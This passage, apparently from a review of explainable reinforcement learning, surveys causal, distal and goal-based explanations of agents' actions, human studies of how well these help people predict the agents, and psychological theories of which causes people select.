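How the program arrives at 3 is also unclear. Madumal and colleagues informally describe this number as the optimal number of depots according to the model. But their formal definition keeps the variables that come before the foil action at their current values and recalculates only those that come after it. The number of supply depots does not come after building barracks in the graph, so applying the definition strictly would leave it at 1.

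### Predicting the agent from the equations

Madumal and colleagues reasoned that a model must be accurate enough to predict the agent's next action if it is to be useful to a person. They therefore had a program predict the action from the equations. For each equation, the program calculated how far the variable would move from its current value, and it predicted the action associated with the largest change. This method assumes that the agent takes the action with the largest effect, an assumption the researchers call an approximation.

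| Environment | State variables | Actions | Correct predictions with linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7% |
| Cartpole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 2 | 83.8% |
| Mountain Car (driving out of a valley) | 3 | 3 | 69.7% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 4 | 68.4% |
| Taxi (collecting passengers on a grid) | 4 | 6 | 68.2% |
| BipedalWalker (walking on two legs) | 14 | 4 | 56.9% |

Decision trees and neural networks improved on linear regression by six percentage points at most. Accuracy was lowest in BipedalWalker because its actions are continuous, which the method cannot handle accurately. The figures are hard to compare across environments, since random guessing would be right half the time in Cartpole but only a quarter of the time in StarCraft. Madumal and colleagues also give no score for always guessing the agent's most common action, which could be high if an agent often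 repeats the same action. They attribute the high StarCraft figure to the game's clear causal structure, and they chose StarCraft for their study of people.

### The study of 120 people

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them into four groups of 30. After learning to recognise the agent's actions, participants watched five 15-second clips of it playing. They could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions about its actions as they liked, and each time they got a written answer and a picture of the relevant part of the graph. One group got explanations from the action influence model, and another got a detailed version whose graph included smaller, atomic actions. A third group got relevant-variable explanations, an older method whose answers take the form "this action is likely to increase that variable". The fourth group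 got no explanations.

All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. In four clips, the behaviour followed a causal chain they had already seen, with different numbers. In the other four, the behaviour was new, but participants could work it out by combining chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

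| Explanation | Mean score | Compared with none | Compared with relevant-variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | p = 0.006 | p = 0.034 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | p = 0.097 | p = 0.316 |
| Relevant-variable | 8.97 | p = 0.930 | |
| None | 8.53 | | |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the two lower groups did little better than that. The researchers also rescored the test with no points for "I don't know", and the averages barely changed. With that scoring, people with causal explanations got about 5.5 of the 8 predictions right, against 4.2 for people without explanations. The improvement is real but not large, and the estimate is imprecise. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about half a point to more than four points out of 16. Participants did slightly worse on the new behaviour than on the familiar kind. Neither their experience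 of StarCraft nor the number of questions they asked correlated significantly with their scores.

The comparison with relevant-variable explanations is more informative, because both groups had something to read. It still can't show that causality was responsible for the benefit, because the causal explanations also named the agent's goal and compared its action with the foil, and the relevant-variable explanations did neither. The detailed version, which contained more causal information, was not significantly better than either baseline. That would fit the finding that people want only a few causes, but the detailed version did not differ significantly from the shorter one either.

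Participants also rated the explanations on five-point scales. They rated the causal ones significantly higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction, by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Compared with no explanation, the causal ones rated significantly higher only for sufficient detail. Participants did not report significantly better understanding in either comparison, even though their predictions improved. Trust did not rise significantly either, although the researchers had expected it to follow from better understanding. They suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent before they trust it, or that this agent was not a trustworthy player.

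The same researchers tested action influence models again in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Ninety people each watched agents in three scenarios built with StarCraft: a battle, a rescue and a construction task shared with the participant. Each person received no explanation in one scenario, causal explanations in another and a newer type of explanation in the third.

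| Scenario | Correct with causal explanations | Correct with none | p-value (z-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 53% | 38% | 0.019 |
| Rescue | 71% | 62% | 0.130 |
| Shared construction | 50% | 46% | 0.518 |

People predicted the agent more accurately with causal explanations in all three scenarios, but the difference was significant only in the battle, which was the same kind of game as in the first study. That difference was significant under a z-test, which treats every prediction as independent even though each person made four per scenario, but not under a t-test (p = 0.056). Each condition had only 30 people per scenario, so the retest could easily have missed a modest benefit. Together, the two studies make it likely that causal explanations help people predict an agent in this kind of game, but they give little reason to expect the same elsewhere.

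### A good idea, or the agent's reason

Someone has to draw the graph before the method can work, which Madumal and colleagues describe as a weakness. Saulières makes the same criticism of the follow-up method, which uses the same graphs. The StarCraft study also relied on linear equations for only nine variables, which the researchers warn was a strong assumption.

A deeper problem is that the equations describe the environment rather than how the agent chooses. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that explanations from the structural equations give the reasons an action would be a good idea, rather than the reasons the agent chose it. In the five-square grid world, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 fetches the key and one with a discount factor of 0.5 takes the coin, but the causal graph is identical for both. The second agent does not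 fetch the key because it gives little weight to delayed rewards, which the graph does not represent.

The method can also make a bad agent look sensible. A poorly trained StarCraft agent might keep building supply depots it doesn't need. The arrows in the causal graph would still lead from depots to army units to destroyed enemies, so a user who asks why the agent built another depot would get a sensible-sounding strategic reason. That explanation would mislead the user about the agent, even though it is correct about StarCraft.

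To get closer to the agent's own reasons, the researchers trained a small decision tree as a surrogate and used the causal graph to filter out irrelevant variables. The tree predicted the agents' actions better than the equations did in all six environments. In Mountain Car, for example, it was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% for linear regression. This supports the researchers' diagnosis, since the tree was trained on the agent's choices, while the equations were fitted to the effects of those choices.

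### Learning the graph from experience

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, also start from Sloman's claim, but their program finds the arrows itself. It takes the variables that describe the current state and action as possible causes, and the variables of the next state as possible effects. For each pair, it draws an arrow if the effect still depends on the cause once all the other possible causes are known. In symbols, with u₋ᵢ standing for every input except uᵢ:

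uᵢ is a cause of vⱼ ⟺ vⱼ is not independent of uᵢ given u₋ᵢ

The program has to take the other inputs into account because the agent's habits create misleading correlations. If an agent builds supply depots at regular intervals, the number of depots rises with the game clock. But given the current number of depots and what the agent is building now, the clock doesn't help predict the next number. The program therefore draws no arrow from time to depots. When Yu and colleagues left this test out and used only a neural network, they got explanations in which the number of depots naturally grew with time.

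The resulting graph covers all actions at once, so the program still needs to know which arrows matter for a particular action. A neural network for each effect gives every cause a weight that depends only on the action:

weight of cause i = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σ exp(kₘ · q))

Here q is a list of numbers that the network computes from the action, kᵢ is a list it has learned for cause i, and the sum runs over all the state variables that cause this effect. The 1 in the denominator reserves a share of the weight for the action itself. Suppose an effect has two causes, for which k · q is 2 and −1. Their weights are 0.84 and 0.04, and the action's weight is about 0.11. If the program ignores weights below 0.1, it drops the second arrow for this action but keeps it for actions where its weight is at least 0.1. Dropping arrows separately for each action turns the single graph into an action influence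 model. Learning a separate graph for each action would split the data into small portions, and it would be impossible with continuous actions.

Yu and colleagues checked the result in an environment they designed to contain misleading correlations. Their method recovered 99.3% of the true dependencies, compared with 97.0% for separate graphs and 90.0% for the neural network's weights without the independence tests.

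To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps, joins the graphs for successive steps and keeps the causal chains that lead to a reward. The agent's policy chooses the later actions in the simulation, so the chains reflect what this agent would do. Madumal and colleagues' chains don't reflect this, because they follow the arrows of a fixed graph.

In one StarCraft task, the agent earns a point for every marine it trains. When asked why the agent builds supply depots, the program can give a complete explanation: the number of depots rises from 7 to 11, the number of barracks starts to rise after two steps, and the number of marines rises from 0 to 6 after four. The minimally complete version mentions only the marines. This time the omission matters, because a beginner who reads the short version won't learn that the agent needs depots to build barracks and barracks to train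 marines.

### What a learned graph can miss

In the same task, the program found no arrow from the number of workers to income, although human players know that more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had not explored building workers enough for the connection to show up in the data.

The graph describes StarCraft incorrectly, but it may be a better basis for explaining this agent than a correct graph, since it contains only what the agent could have learned from its experience. Someone drawing the graph by hand would probably have included the missing arrow, and the program might then have credited the agent with an economic strategy it had no chance to learn. However, if a user asks why the agent didn't train more workers, the answer should be that it never learned what they are good for, and neither graph leads to that answer.

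A similar gap appeared in Lunar Lander, where the program found no causes for whether the craft comes to rest. Yu and colleagues say that the policy gave too few opportunities to discover these causes and that resting is not an important consideration for the agent. The data support the first claim better, because failing to find a cause is not evidence that the effect is unimportant to the agent.

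Yu and colleagues still need a person to supply the list of variables. The original StarCraft interface has hundreds, which they reduced to six. They also assume that, given the current state and action, each variable's next value arises independently of the others. A random gust of wind that both moved and tilted the lander would break this assumption. Finally, they assume that no two influences cancel exactly. If two did, the tests would miss a real dependence.

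Their program can also train the agent on simulated experience generated by the learned model. They argue that this makes the explanations more faithful, because the same model is used to train the agent and to explain it. The argument has some force, but the policy is still a separate neural network that does not use the causal graph to pick actions. The explanations describe what the agent trained on, and the policy may have learned something different from it. The main experiments measured how accurate the graphs were and how fast the agents learned, not whether people understood the explanations.

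### Disturbing the agent to see what matters

According to *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026), Gyevnar and colleagues extended causal explanation to groups of agents in 2024, and in 2025 Nashed and colleagues built a unified causal framework for explaining agents' actions.

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, experiment on the trained agent instead of using a predefined graph. They add a small random change to each of its actions during a run and record the total reward. From many such runs, they learn a causal model with two variables: a cause, Z, which summarises the states and actions of a whole run, and the total reward, Y. The model relates the two by a straight line plus noise. They look for a summary under which changes to Z affect Y in the small model in the same way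 that changes to the actions affect the reward in the full system. The summary adds up separate contributions from each variable at each moment, so a reader can look up which ones raised or lowered the reward.

They tried this on agents that had learned to swing a pendulum upright. One agent got higher rewards when it swung the pendulum clockwise than anticlockwise. The task is the same in both directions, so no causal graph of the pendulum could have shown this difference. The researchers found it by disturbing the agent and the pendulum together and letting the policy react. In a simulation of a robot playing table tennis, they found that swinging the arm forward too early led to low rewards.

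This partly explains the agent as well as its surroundings. But it explains why a policy does well or badly over a whole run, not why the agent made a particular move. Kekić and colleagues present their results as heat maps for practitioners who want to find faults, and a non-expert would need someone to explain them.

### Showing what the agent expected

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents explanations designed for non-experts. The agent was model-based, so it already had a network that predicted the next state. The researchers trained a second network on the same experience in reverse order to predict the previous state from the next one. Given the action a user wanted, this reverse model generates the state the agent should have been in to take it. This counterfactual state is like those in Olson and colleagues'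 study, but it comes from a model trained on the agent's experience of how its world changes.

In their experiment, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game world where recipes used odd ingredients such as lava. The researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object, and participants had to pick the object and the correct description of what had happened to it. They had a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both correctly. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and for 37 people, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected to see.

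Those with the extra pictures identified the cause 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. They also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the others. Both groups found it hardest to notice that a non-essential object had disappeared, with 27% correct in one group and 3% in the other.

The difference is large, but the experiment suited the method unusually well. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single fixed layout so that any alteration would confuse it. The reverse model had learned from the same layout, so its pictures resembled the original, and participants could find the cause of a failure by comparing two images. An agent trained in varied surroundings might fail for reasons that this comparison would not reveal. Singh and colleagues also hope that people could use the pictures to rearrange the surroundings so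 that the agent does what they want, but they have not yet tested this.

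## Choosing which causes to mention

A causal graph can include every cause of an agent's action, but someone who asks about the action wants to hear only one or two. A minimally complete explanation includes causes based on their position in the causal chain. People use other criteria when they explain things to each other, and some researchers have tried to build those criteria into programs.

### Abnormal events, intentions and goals

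Lightning, oxygen and dry leaves all help to cause a forest fire, but the colour of the trees does not. In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) distinguish between identifying which factors are causes and judging how much each cause matters, which is causal selection. Someone could in principle know exactly how fires start and still have no opinion on whether the lightning was more of a cause than the oxygen, but in practice people pick the lightning without effort.

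Older theories held that people look for whatever correlates with the effect, as a statistician might. *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (Hilton and Slugoski, 1986) proposed that they look for an abnormal condition instead. Miller describes an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that used the fatal car accident whose 30 causes Hilton charted. Mr Jones drove home by an unusual route in one version of the story, and left early but took his normal route in another. Participants imagined they were his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". They tended to undo whichever event was unusual in their version, though they did not simply pick the least probable event in the story. When they imagined being relatives of the teenager who drove into him, they more often undid something the teenager had done.

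Whether a cause was intentional can matter more than whether it was abnormal. In a study by Vittorio Girotto and colleagues, a Mr Bianchi came home late to find his wife unconscious, and she later died. He had stopped at a bar, and three things outside his control, such as heavy traffic, had also delayed him. Participants overwhelmingly imagined undoing the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence and whether or not it was unusual for him. Hilton and colleagues found something similar for an accident on an icy road. Depending on the version, the ice formed because someone had deliberately sprayed the road, someone had unintentionally wet it, or there had been a storm. Participants rated the deliberate action as the best explanation of the accident, followed by the unintentional action and then the storm.

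People can explain an action by citing its goal or a precondition that made it possible. "Fred was hungry" is a better explanation of why Fred went to a restaurant than "Fred had money in his pocket". McClure and Hilton found that people prefer the goal for ordinary actions, but that preconditions matter more when they are unlikely to hold or when the action fails. For example, if Fred didn't get a coffee, his lack of money is a better explanation than his wish for one.

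*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* cites a 1997 paper by McClure and Hilton in support of mentioning goals, but that paper's subtitle is "When preconditions are better explanations than goals". A template that always ends with the agent's goal therefore ignores the cases where a precondition explains more. Mentioning the goal works when the agent is walking to the exit with the key in hand, but if the agent is stuck in front of the door, a viewer needs to be told that it has no key.

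### Scoring a rare cause and a common one

Quillien and Lucas illustrate their theory with a game. Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes. The first box contains one green ball and nine black ones, and the second contains four blue balls and six black ones. She wins only if both balls are coloured. She draws the green ball and a blue one, so she wins. Both balls were necessary for the win, so the question is which one people will call the cause.

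According to the theory, people imagine other ways the round could have gone, and they judge each cause by how strongly it correlates with winning across those imagined rounds. They favour alternatives that are likely and also close to what really happened. The probability of imagining that a variable X has the value x is

SP(X = x) = s · δ(x) + (1 − s) · Pr(x)

where Pr(x) is the ordinary probability of x, and δ(x) is 1 if x actually happened and 0 if it did not. The setting s says how closely the imagination sticks to the facts. With s = 0.5, Alice draws green in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of imagined rounds and blue in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70%. A thousand imagined rounds would divide like this:

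| Balls drawn | Rounds | Wins if she needs both | Wins if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and blue | 385 | Yes | Yes |
| Green and black | 165 | No | Yes |
| Black and blue | 315 | No | Yes |
| Two black | 135 | No | No |

Alice needs both a green and a blue ball to win, so she wins 70% of the rounds in which she draws green (385 of 550) but only 55% of those in which she draws blue (385 of 700). The correlation with winning is 0.72 for green and 0.52 for blue, so green, the rarer cause, gets the credit. If one coloured ball were enough to win, the correlations would be 0.44 for green and 0.60 for blue, and we would expect people to name blue, the more common cause, instead.

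People do reverse their choice in this way. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, predicted the reversal, which they call abnormal deflation, and confirmed it in two studies. Their measure is different. In the version Quillien and Lucas use, the strength of a cause C is

(1 − SP(C)) · necessity + SP(C) · sufficiency

Necessity is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without C, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the probability that adding C would have produced the outcome in imagined rounds that had neither C nor the outcome. In the original game, green scores 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.835 and blue scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.685, so green scores higher on this measure too.

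When Quillien and Lucas reanalysed nine existing studies, both measures fitted people's judgements well. They then ran four experiments with more complicated causal structures, and the results favoured the correlation. The question is still open. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) tested people on chancy causes, both close to the outcome and remote from it. A newer model, the Exogenous Sampler, did as well as the leading ones, but all of them had shortcomings.

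Many researchers think that people select causes in this way because the selected causes would also produce the effect in slightly different circumstances. Oxygen is a poor choice for the forest fire because it is usually present without a fire. This is a good reason for an explanation program to select causes the same way, since someone predicting an agent needs causes that will still apply next time.

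### What is normal for an unfamiliar agent

To use either measure, a program needs to know how likely each cause was. Probabilities taken from the obvious source, the record of an RL agent's games, can give the wrong answer. In the five-square grid world, the door is locked at the start of every game. Because this never varies, it cannot correlate with anything, so a program using the record would never mention the lock, even though someone seeing the grid for the first time needs to hear about it more than anything else.

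Hilton and Slugoski's theory avoids this mistake because, as Miller explains it, speakers judge abnormality against the background knowledge they think they share with the listener. The experiment on George's assault charge fits this, since people chose causes they thought their partner didn't know about. So what counts as abnormal can differ between two people who ask the same question about the same move.

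A poor choice of cause can also mislead people about things the explanation does not mention. *Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2021) gives the example of Suzy, a student who has to pass both physiology and anatomy to get into medical school and is weak in one of them. If she says she got in because she passed anatomy, most listeners would conclude that anatomy was her weak subject, since people tend to cite the unusual event. In one experiment, participants who knew how the causes combined inferred from an explanation which event had been unusual. In another, participants who knew which event was unusual inferred how the causes combined.

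A person who has never watched a StarCraft agent may not know how many marines it usually has or how the program that explains its actions selects causes. If the program explains that the agent attacked because it had ten marines, she may infer that it seldom has ten. But the program might have chosen that fact by a fixed rule that ignores how often it occurs. The program could prevent this by adding how many marines the agent usually has.

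Norms can also be about what someone ought to do, and Kirfel and colleagues found the same patterns of inference for these norms. A newcomer doesn't know what the agent usually does but may have firm views on how a sensible player or driver behaves. She is then likely to judge the agent's moves as normal or abnormal by those standards, which did not influence its training unless the designer wrote them into the reward.

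### How 30 people explained a StarCraft player

Most research on selection concerns people's explanations of accidents, games and each other's actions. *Distal Explanations* adds a study of how people explain an RL agent. Thirty people watched clips of the agent playing StarCraft II. Ten saw only the clips, ten also got explanations that named relevant variables, and ten got causal explanations from an action influence model. Each participant then saw eight new situations, predicted the agent's next action in each and wrote an explanation in their own words, for a total of 240 explanations.

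The researchers tagged the ideas in these texts, most often the agent's actions and features of its situation, such as how many barracks it had. The third most common tag was time, which they describe as references to future actions. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers for attacks. Some participants used causal language even when they had not received causal explanations.

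The researchers write in their introduction that the explanations "predominantly" referred to a future action. That is too strong, because the tag for such references came third and also covered any other reference to time. A more serious problem is that participants wrote each explanation on the same page where they had just predicted the agent's next move, so they already had the future in mind. The study shows that people readily explain an agent's move by what it will do later, but they might do so less often if they weren't first asked for a prediction.

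The researchers also checked 11 earlier explanation methods and found that none mentioned future actions. This is a little unfair to van der Waa and colleagues, whose explanations consist of simulated consequences.

### Opportunity chains and two meanings of "distal"

Hilton and colleagues distinguish several types of causal chain. In an unfolding chain, each event causes the next. For example, pressing a switch sends current to a lamp, and the current lights it. In an opportunity chain, A enables B without making it happen, and B causes C. The chain from the key to the door to the reward in the grid world is of this type.

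Psychologists call a cause "distal" when it is far back from the outcome, so the distal event in an opportunity chain is A. In the accident on the icy road, A is the storm that left water there the day before. *Distal Explanations* uses "distal" for B instead, because the researchers look ahead from the agent's current action, A, to a later action that A makes possible.

The two uses involve different questions. In the road experiment, participants explained C, the accident, and chose among its causes. Someone who asks why the agent is building barracks wants an explanation of A. B hasn't happened yet, so it can't be a cause of A and is closer to a goal. The evidence that people prefer goals when they explain ordinary actions therefore supports distal explanations more directly than the research on accidents does.

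### How the program builds a distal explanation

The program starts with its surrogate decision tree, which has only as many leaves as the agent has actions. To explain an action, it lists the variables tested on the path to that action's leaf. For building a supply depot in the StarCraft battle, these are the number of army units (4) and the number of barracks (1).

Next, the program compares these variables with the causal chain from the action to the reward and drops any that are not on it. *Distal Explanations* is inconsistent about which of the two remains. Its description of this step keeps the number of barracks, but its sample explanation mentions only the four army units and the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. Either way the answer gets shorter, but the tree used both variables to predict the agent's choice, so the filter can leave out something the agent responded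 to merely because it plays no part in what the action achieves.

For a "why not" question, the program looks for a small change that would make the tree choose the action the user asked about. In the researchers' example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The tree chooses the depot when there are more than two barracks. The program lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, just below that threshold, and the tree chooses barracks instead. The program then contrasts 3 with 1.99. A user would understand "fewer than two" more easily.

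Finally, the program uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, to find the enabled action. From the agent's recent states and actions, the network predicts the next action along the causal chain. The program adds this action to the explanation if it belongs to the current action's causal chain.

The researchers define the distal action as the one that depends most on the current action, but the network learns which action tends to come next. If an agent always attacked after training marines, the network would learn to predict an attack even if the agent could have attacked without them. The causal chain excludes some of these coincidences, but only if the person who drew the graph drew it correctly.

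The difference from a causal explanation is easiest to see when the agent trains a marine and the user asks why it didn't build barracks. The causal explanation is that training a marine gives the agent more units, which it needs to destroy the enemy. The distal explanation adds that the agent has fewer units than the optimal 18 and that training a marine enables it to attack. It therefore contains both a number and a future action that the causal explanation lacks. (The number itself is puzzling, because the paper gives the counterfactual value in this example as 5.)

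### The test with 90 people

In the retest of action influence models, each of the 90 participants received distal explanations, the newer type, in one of their three scenarios. For every prediction, they chose among three actions and "I don't know".

| Scenario | None | Causal | Distal | Distal against causal (z-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% | p = 0.297 |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% | p = 0.095 |
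| Shared construction | 46% | 50% | 81% | p < 0.001 |

The paper gives two figures for causal explanations in the battle. Its test statistics fit the figure of 53%, or 64 correct predictions out of 120.

Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, even under the stricter t-test. Causal explanations received weaker support from the same people. Distal explanations did significantly better than causal ones only in the construction task, but the difference there was large. Participants' opinions followed a similar pattern. In the construction task, about twice as many participants gave the top rating to distal explanations as to causal ones for completeness, sufficient detail, satisfaction and understanding. In the battle, the ratings differed significantly only for sufficient detail, and in the rescue they did not differ significantly.

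The large effect in the construction task is hard to interpret because, unlike in the other tasks, the researchers asked participants what they themselves would do, rather than what the agent would do next. The participant and the agent each controlled part of the map, and together they had to build a series of structures that led to an elite unit. The question therefore tested whether people knew how to help the agent, which is not quite the same as understanding its policy. Each step also unlocked another, so an explanation that named the next step may have come close to giving the answer away. Such an explanation would still be useful to someone working with the agent.

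The researchers say they do not know why distal explanations helped so much more in this task. Their experiment can't show that mentioning the future action was responsible, because the distal explanations also came from a different model and included numbers. A version with the numbers but without the future action would have separated the effects of those two features.

### Ranking causes by simulation

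Distal explanations need a causal graph that someone has to draw. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid this with CEMA, a method that applies Quillien and Lucas's theory directly and needs only a simulator that can play a situation forward in different ways. They tested it on a simulated self-driving car controlled by IGP2, a planner that predicts where other vehicles are heading and searches through possible manoeuvres for a good one. IGP2 is not a learned policy, and it has explicit goals that an explanation can include.

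In one scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car and slows down to turn right, and the car changes lanes. A passenger asks why. CEMA rewinds to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways things could have gone. In some of them the car changes lanes, and in others it doesn't. CEMA then answers in two ways:

- For an answer about the car's aims, it compares the average rewards in the two groups, which cover things like travel time and collisions. Travel time differs most, so the passenger hears that changing lanes will get the car to its goal sooner.
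- For an answer about the other vehicles, it describes each one by yes-or-no features, such as whether it is slowing down, and fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from them. The features with the largest weights become the explanation, here that the vehicle in front is slowing down.

Rewinding only a few seconds keeps the imagined situations close to the real one, much as the setting s does in Quillien and Lucas's formula. CEMA still found the main causes when Gyevnar and colleagues raised the number of vehicles in this scenario to 20, which produced 180 features, most of them irrelevant. They judged correctness by comparing CEMA's causes with explanations from the paper that introduced IGP2. Stefano Albrecht, one of Gyevnar's colleagues on the study, was also the lead author of that paper, so the standard was expert but not independent.

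Quillien and Lucas equate correlation with causal strength only when the effect cannot influence the supposed cause. CEMA's correlations may not always meet this condition. One of its answers is that the other vehicle "will be slower than us", which it measures partly after the lane change has begun. By then, changing lanes may have let the car speed up, so the other vehicle's relative slowness may be partly a result of the decision it is supposed to explain.

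Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to watch animations of the scenarios and explain the car's behaviour. Another 200 people rated CEMA's explanations and the best-rated human ones on a five-point scale. CEMA's explanations scored at least as well overall, and 0.22 points higher when nothing distinguished them from the human ones. Participants who had seen the explanations trusted self-driving cars slightly more than those who had not, though trust remained low. Several said they would prefer a more cautious car, so they were judging its decisions by how a car should drive. The study did not test whether the explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour.

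Gyevnar and colleagues say that a trained RL policy could also supply the simulations. This should work where chance or other agents make each run different. In the five-square grid world, though, the agent always makes the same move in the same state, so rewinding the game 100 times would produce 100 identical runs, with no variation to correlate. The designer would have to introduce variation, for example by unlocking the door in some runs or starting the agent with the key in others. How often each change occurred would affect which cause ranked highest.

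## Explaining actions by goals and expected rewards

CEMA could explain a lane change by the car's goal because IGP2, the planner that drives the car, has explicit goals. A trained RL agent has a reward signal and learned values instead. People who watch it will probably still ask what it is trying to do, since they explain most deliberate behaviour in terms of goals.

### Reasons and causes

Bertram Malle's theory of how people explain behaviour starts by distinguishing intentional from unintentional behaviour. People explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, as in "Anne slipped because the path was icy". They mostly explain intentional behaviour by the agent's reasons, which Malle divides into beliefs, desires and valuings (likes and dislikes). For example, they might say that Anne watered the garden because she thought the soil was dry (a belief), because she wanted the tomatoes to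 survive (a desire), or because she enjoys gardening (a valuing).

*The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* points out that the theory also covers explanations of intentional acts that don't give the agent's reasons. A causal history explains where the reasons came from, for example that Anne grew up on a farm. An enabling factor explains how she managed to do it, for example that she had a hose. The same reason can also be worded in different ways, such as "because she thought the soil was dry" and "because the soil was dry", but only the first mentions a mental state.

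The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) explains that someone can take this stance towards a robot without thinking that its beliefs really exist. Similarly, people who complain that the car doesn't want to start are not claiming that it has a mind.

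Goals can be good predictors because they stay the same when circumstances change. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* gives the example of someone who intends to drive home. If her usual road is closed, she will take another, so her intention predicts where she ends up better than her usual route does.

### How people explain robots and cars

There is fair evidence that people explain machines this way. Thellman and de Graaf cite two studies, including de Graaf and Malle's *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), as evidence that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans. Datteri adds that few experiments have set out to study whether people believe robots have minds, so talk of a robot's beliefs may be only a convenient way of speaking.

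People can also credit a robot with abilities it lacks. Thellman and de Graaf report an online survey in which 155 people watched a video of a man trying to trick a robot called Pepper. He distracted it and moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one. Of the participants, 19% explained the robot's behaviour by attributing to it a belief that the man was deceiving it, though robots arguably cannot form beliefs about someone else's mind. These participants were also less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation.

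In the larger car study, 54 people watched short animations of traffic scenes, 14 in all, and wrote about the behaviour of a blue car in response to four prompts. One prompt asked for a description, and the others asked why the car took these actions rather than others to reach its goal, how the scene had influenced it, and what changes to the scene would make it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the 986 explanations that answered the last three prompts.

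Raters slightly preferred explanations written for the goal prompt to those written for the prompt about changes, but they preferred explanations written for the prompt about influences by about as much. The stronger evidence for explaining actions by their purpose is that the more a rater thought an explanation mentioned the car's goals, desires or intentions, the higher she rated it, whichever prompt the writer had answered. No other feature predicted the ratings as well. However, the same rater judged both how good an explanation was and how much it mentioned goals, so someone who liked an explanation may have scored it generously on both.

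The comparison between human and machine drivers is also limited. The researchers told half of the writers that the car was self-driving and the rest only that it was a car, and this made no difference to how good or how purposeful the explanations seemed. But the questions about quality called it a self-driving car for every rater. The result therefore shows that people write much the same explanations either way, but not that readers want the same explanations from a human driver as from a machine.

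The low ratings for counterfactuals apply only to those that change the scene, which is what the prompt asked writers to do, as in "if there had been no pedestrians, the car would not have stopped". A counterfactual that changes the action can express a purpose, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have hit the pedestrians". Van der Waa and colleagues give users simulated consequences of this second type, so the low ratings are not evidence against them. The ratings are a reason for caution about methods that answer with a changed state, but even there the result may depend on the system. In an earlier study of a simple program that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit, people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones.

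### Does a learned agent have reasons?

Some programs store the beliefs and goals needed to explain their actions by reasons. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes belief-desire-intention agents, which represent their beliefs and goals as symbols and choose actions by reasoning over them. Such an agent can log its beliefs and goals and, when someone asks about an action, look up the ones that led to it. Sado and colleagues class model-free RL agents as reactive because they respond to each situation as it comes.

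Treating the reward as a desire and the Q-value as a belief about the future does not fill the gap. A Q-value combines how much something is worth with how soon and how surely the agent will get it, so nobody can recover a separate belief from it. In the five-square grid world, this treatment gives the explanation "the agent went left because it wants to reach the exit and believes the key is on the left", but the Q-value does not support the claim about what the agent believes. Its value of 7.29 comes from a reward of 10 four moves away, and a reward of 9 three moves away would give the same number.

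The agent's desire is also doubtful, because the designer chose the reward. In Malle's terms, the reward and the training belong to the causal history. A true explanation of the move that attributes no mental states to the agent is "Its designer rewarded it for reaching the exit, and in training going left led there soonest." This explanation is longer, and it sounds less like an answer to the question.

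Finally, the agent may learn to pursue something other than what the designer rewarded. Suppose the designer trains the agent in the usual grid and then moves the key to square 3. The table still gives 7.29 for going left, so the agent walks to the empty square. An agent that wanted the key and could see the grid would go right. In a real example, Singh and colleagues trained agents to make coffee in a fixed layout, and some failed after the researchers removed an object that the recipe did not need. Removing it would not have stopped someone who wanted coffee.

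There is still a case for accepting explanations by beliefs and desires, because people accept them from each other. A doctor explains a decision by giving her reasons, and no one expects her to explain it by her brain activity, even though those reasons may not be what caused the decision. Asking more of a machine would be a double standard. Thellman and de Graaf recommend that robots explain their intentional actions by giving reasons in terms of beliefs and desires, because people understand such explanations.

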